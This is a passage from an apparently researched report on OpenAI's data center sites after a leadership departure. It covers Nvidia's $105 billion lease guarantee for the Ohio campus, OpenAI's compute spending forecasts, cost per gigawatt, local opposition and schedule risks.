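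| Pike County, Ohio | Whole-facility lease from SB Energy | About 8 GW of IT power | First 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | Non-binding terms with the county in November |

Abilene, which Crusoe had begun before Stargate existed, is nearly finished. Only two of its eight buildings were running in early March. Epoch AI's November estimate of 824 MW of IT power implies that the whole site draws 990 to 1,150 MW at its peak, out of a planned 1,200 MW. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, so it doesn't show whether the last building met Crusoe's mid-2026 target. If that building was late, the delay began before Malone left.

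In August, Osmonbekov listed the Michigan campus, at more than 1 GW, among the capacity OpenAI had added since the previous September. OpenAI neither builds the site nor buys its chips, so losing a data center designer should matter less there than in Georgia.

The Georgia project is the closest to Malone's original job. Constantin called it the first site OpenAI had designed and led itself. The Milam County deal in Texas already included OpenAI's design, but SB Energy builds and owns that campus. In Georgia, OpenAI also chose the land, in an industrial park near Rincon, and holds the power contract.

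Katti explained the plan in July, according to *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. He said OpenAI had learned from two or three generations of AI data centers how to build faster and more cheaply, and that it now wanted to lead the design and might run part of the site itself. He also wanted a standard design for OpenAI's data centers, which the company would gradually publish, much as Meta did with its Open Compute Project in 2011. Malone had worked on this kind of design program at Google and Meta, and he left OpenAI about a month after Katti announced it.

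In its announcement, OpenAI also promised the site's neighbors that it would pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure the site needs, and would cut the site's power use during periods of high demand before residential customers felt any effect. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, described the commitments as an attempt to avoid the opposition that other data centers had faced.

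The Ohio campus is the largest of the four and has had the most public activity since August. It is on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, partly on federal land, according to NVIDIA's announcement. Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, visited Cincinnati in October to promote the campus and its power supply (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

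On November 18, the Pike County commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy. Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that SB Energy and the county had finalized the document at 1:30 that morning. The term sheet (Pike County, 2026) allows for up to 17 data center buildings, each of which would be exempt from real property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy and its partners would pay local schools and governments $1.5 billion if they built all 17. Only $120 million of that is due whether or not any building is operating. The county still wanted public comments before it signed a binding agreement.

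### How Nvidia's guarantee works

SB Energy has to borrow against a tenant that lenders judged too risky in 2025, and Nvidia's guarantee solves that problem. In a quarterly report filed on August 26, Nvidia (2026) put the guarantee's total at no more than $105 billion, for leases on about 4.25 GW of IT power, and attached the form of the contract with many terms blacked out. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it supports begins. The guaranteed amount grows as SB Energy completes each of nine construction phases, then shrinks over that phase's 20-year lease.

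Payment can come due if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent or still hasn't paid its rent and power costs when the grace periods run out. In either case, SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it. Before that point, Nvidia can make the missed payments itself to keep the lease in force.

After a trigger, Nvidia has some time to verify the default and choose what to do. It can take over the lease or find another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or put the property up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year while it covers certain costs. Dina gave a simpler sequence than the contract does, in which SB Energy first tries to relet the site and then to sell it.

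According to the summary of Nvidia's August 17 filing in State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), if the site goes to a new tenant or buyer, Nvidia owes the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers. The minimum values are in a confidential schedule. Under the contract, they consist of data center, power and transmission costs, so they don't include the chips.

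The contract combines elements of a lease guarantee and a guarantee of the buildings' value. The largest payment depends on what the property is worth, but Nvidia may also have to cover some lease and power costs, for instance while it decides what to do. It never has to cover everything OpenAI owes. SB Energy must meet the lease's conditions for readiness before Nvidia can owe the largest payment on a building, so the construction risk stays with SB Energy and its lenders.

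State of AI pointed out that OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia comes due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent, when it is least likely to be able to repay. That is mostly right, but the promise still has some value, because a company can miss payments and later recover, and Nvidia would have a claim on whatever was left in a bankruptcy.

The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, since it is essentially a substitute for a rating that OpenAI doesn't have. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. OpenAI will therefore need other sites for most of the AMD and self-designed chips it announced in 2025.

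### An example of a default

Nvidia blacked out the exact loss formula, so the figures in this example are invented. Their scale is realistic, because $105 billion over nine phases averages just under $12 billion per phase.

Suppose OpenAI stops paying for one phase in the sixth year of its lease, when the guaranteed minimum value has fallen to $9 billion. Nvidia asks SB Energy to look for a new tenant. SB Energy finds one, but the new lease is worth only $6 billion. Nvidia pays SB Energy the $3 billion difference, which OpenAI then owes Nvidia. If OpenAI is bankrupt and its creditors get 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers $600 million and loses $2.4 billion.

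Nvidia would owe nothing if a new tenant matched the guaranteed value, but $7 billion if the best offer was a sale for $2 billion. State of AI argued that a shortfall is more likely, because the collapse of OpenAI would probably coincide with weak demand for AI data centers everywhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects other customers to want the site, because many kinds of companies can use Nvidia's hardware. A competitor that had beaten OpenAI might want the space, but few companies would if OpenAI failed because spending on AI had collapsed.

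Nvidia could probably survive the worst case. Its net income in the six months to July 26 was $118 billion, more than the guarantee's cap. But that profit also depends on demand for chips, so it could shrink just when the guarantee came due.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

The Wall Street Journal first reported a possible $250 billion guarantee in July. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) repeated that figure and described separate talks on $350 billion of financing for the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day because investors worried about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers' purchases. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* reported that by August 14, Nvidia had cut the proposal to less than $120 billion and limited it at first to half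 of the project. Nvidia signed a $105 billion guarantee on August 17.

Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. The July figure works out to about $31 billion per gigawatt of IT power over 8 GW, and the final cap to about $25 billion per gigawatt over 4.25 GW. If Nvidia had kept the July rate for 4.25 GW, the cap would have been $133 billion. So roughly $117 billion of the $145 billion cut came from covering fewer gigawatts and $28 billion from covering less per gigawatt, assuming the July figure was for the whole campus.

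Nvidia also holds an option to support about 3.8 GW more. At the same rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion. The smaller number that investors welcomed may therefore reflect a delay as much as a reduction. OpenAI is the customer for all 8 GW, but Nvidia has committed to backing only a little over half, so SB Energy may need another guarantor for the rest.

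### OpenAI's spending figures

Four totals for OpenAI's compute spending circulated in 2026. The averages below treat "by 2030" as the five years from 2026 through 2030.

| Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Eight years from late 2025 | $175 billion |
| $600 billion | By 2030 | $120 billion |
| $665 billion | By 2030 | $133 billion |
| $750 billion | By 2030 | $150 billion |

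The $1.4 trillion figure is the oldest and broadest. Sam Altman used it in November 2025 for OpenAI's commitments over the next eight years, a few days after describing it as the cost of about 30 GW. It is the total of deals for capacity that would arrive over many years, while the figures for 2030 are forecasts of what OpenAI itself will spend by then. OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion target in February 2026. Cailian reported that OpenAI had raised its forecast to $750 billion by late August.

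The $665 billion figure is harder to explain. It looks like the sum of a detailed forecast, while $600 billion looks like a round target. The $65 billion difference is not much more than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, so rounding and a different starting date could account for nearly all of it.

Most of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion could be due to the figures' different end dates, 2033 and 2030, though many people took it as a retreat. If OpenAI spent $600 billion by the end of 2030, it would have to spend the other $800 billion from 2031 to 2033, or $267 billion a year. With the newer forecast of $750 billion, that falls to $217 billion a year. Both amounts are enormous, but OpenAI's two largest sites will not be complete until 2032, so its spending should still be rising then. The figures don't show whether OpenAI still regards the whole $1.4 trillion as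 committed.

*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports Nvidia's forecast that it could earn $600 billion by 2030 from supplying 16 GW of OpenAI's capacity. That is 80% of OpenAI's latest forecast for all its compute spending, which also has to cover rent, electricity and any chips from other suppliers. The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if cloud companies such as Oracle buy many of the Nvidia chips and OpenAI pays for them gradually, partly after 2030. Nvidia's figure also assumes that it exercises its option in Ohio.

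### Why Georgia looks cheap

OpenAI's 2025 plan for Stargate was $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Georgia's $30 billion for 3.2 GW comes to only about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. The figure in local coverage was lower still because Van Brimmer (2026), in *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia*, reported only the $20 billion OpenAI had promised to invest in the county in exchange for tax incentives. 金融界 gave both numbers and quoted Katti as saying that the total would exceed $30 billion if the site reached its full 3.2 GW.

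Most of the gap is the cost of chips, which the Georgia figure almost certainly leaves out. The rest arises because the 3.2 GW is grid power, which supports only 2.3 to 2.7 GW of computing hardware. The $30 billion therefore works out to $11 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Nvidia's forecast of $600 billion for 16 GW implies about $37.5 billion per gigawatt for the hardware. Adding that brings Georgia to between $48.6 billion and $50.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This is close to Stargate's $50 billion, but the inputs are too uncertain to support so close a match, partly because nobody has said whether Stargate's 10 GW meant IT power or whole facilities. If it meant whole facilities, Georgia would come to $36 billion to $41 billion on the same basis, which might make it somewhat cheaper than Stargate. Either way, Georgia is not a bargain by comparison, and its full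 cost with chips would be more than $115 billion.

The reported cost of the Ohio site includes the chips. Lilly (2026), in *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center*, put the whole buildout at $500 billion, or $50 billion for each of the 10 GW of power generation planned there. Huang estimated that the first 4.25 GW could bring Nvidia up to $200 billion. This suggests hardware costs of up to $47 billion per gigawatt, so the true total could be higher than $500 billion.

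### Local opposition

Opposition to data centers grew during 2026 and had begun to stop projects. In a Gallup poll released in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, according to Osmonbekov. Residents had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). OpenAI's largest site, in Ohio, may be better protected than most. People with knowledge of the project told Rooprai and Bautzer that opposition was unlikely to delay construction,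 because the state supports it and the companies have promised $80 million for community projects. However, these people had an interest in the deal and spoke before the November votes.

### Whether any site slipped

The Next Web argued in August that the announced timelines for Abilene, Georgia and Ohio were the only public measure of whether Malone's exit mattered. By early December, no site had clearly missed an announced date because of something that happened after August. That result was almost certain so early, because Abilene was almost complete when Malone left and the first capacity in Georgia and Ohio isn't due until 2028.

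Nvidia's quarterly report puts the completion of the first Ohio phase in fiscal 2029, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029. This is consistent with the 2028 date in the August announcement and does not indicate a delay.

Pike County's term sheet gave 2026 as the expected start of construction in Ohio, but with six weeks of the year left, the county and SB Energy had no binding agreement. A start in early 2027 would be a small delay. It need not hold up the first 800 MW, since the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, but it would leave little spare time before an opening in 2028.

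Power is the larger risk for the rest of the Ohio campus. As of November 19, state regulators were still considering the first gas-fired plant, of 1.7 GW, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). The developers plan 9.2 GW of gas power in all. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, also described the Piketon campus as waiting for power. The first 800 MW can mostly use existing power infrastructure, so a permit delay would affect the later phases first.

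Financing could also hold up the work. Rooprai and Bautzer reported that, in August, SB Energy had not settled how much equity the project would have and might raise some of it by listing itself on the stock market. The loans would follow only after that. Nvidia's guarantee makes lending safer once a building is ready, but lenders still have to fund the construction first.

None of these problems depends much on who runs data centers at OpenAI. SB Energy develops the Ohio site and, with its partners, handles the power plants, the loans and the talks with the county. A change of leadership at OpenAI could still slow design decisions, especially with nine phases to plan, but it is unlikely to explain a late permit or tax agreement.

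A change of leadership could do the most damage in Georgia. The Next Web argued that relationships with utilities, planning authorities and builders belong to individuals, and in Georgia OpenAI deals with them directly. Within two months the company lost Malone and moved Katti, who had led the project, to an advisory role. But OpenAI already had an agreement with Georgia Power when Malone left, and Mayo and Lazarov were in place to handle construction and engineering. In July, financing was the most uncertain part of the project because OpenAI still needed partners.

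OpenAI's clearest cutbacks came before Malone left. It declined the Abilene extension early in the year, paused its UK project in April, and had scaled back plans in Norway by July, according to 金融界. Those decisions reflected the cost of capital, energy prices and changing chip needs, which remained problems for whoever held the job.
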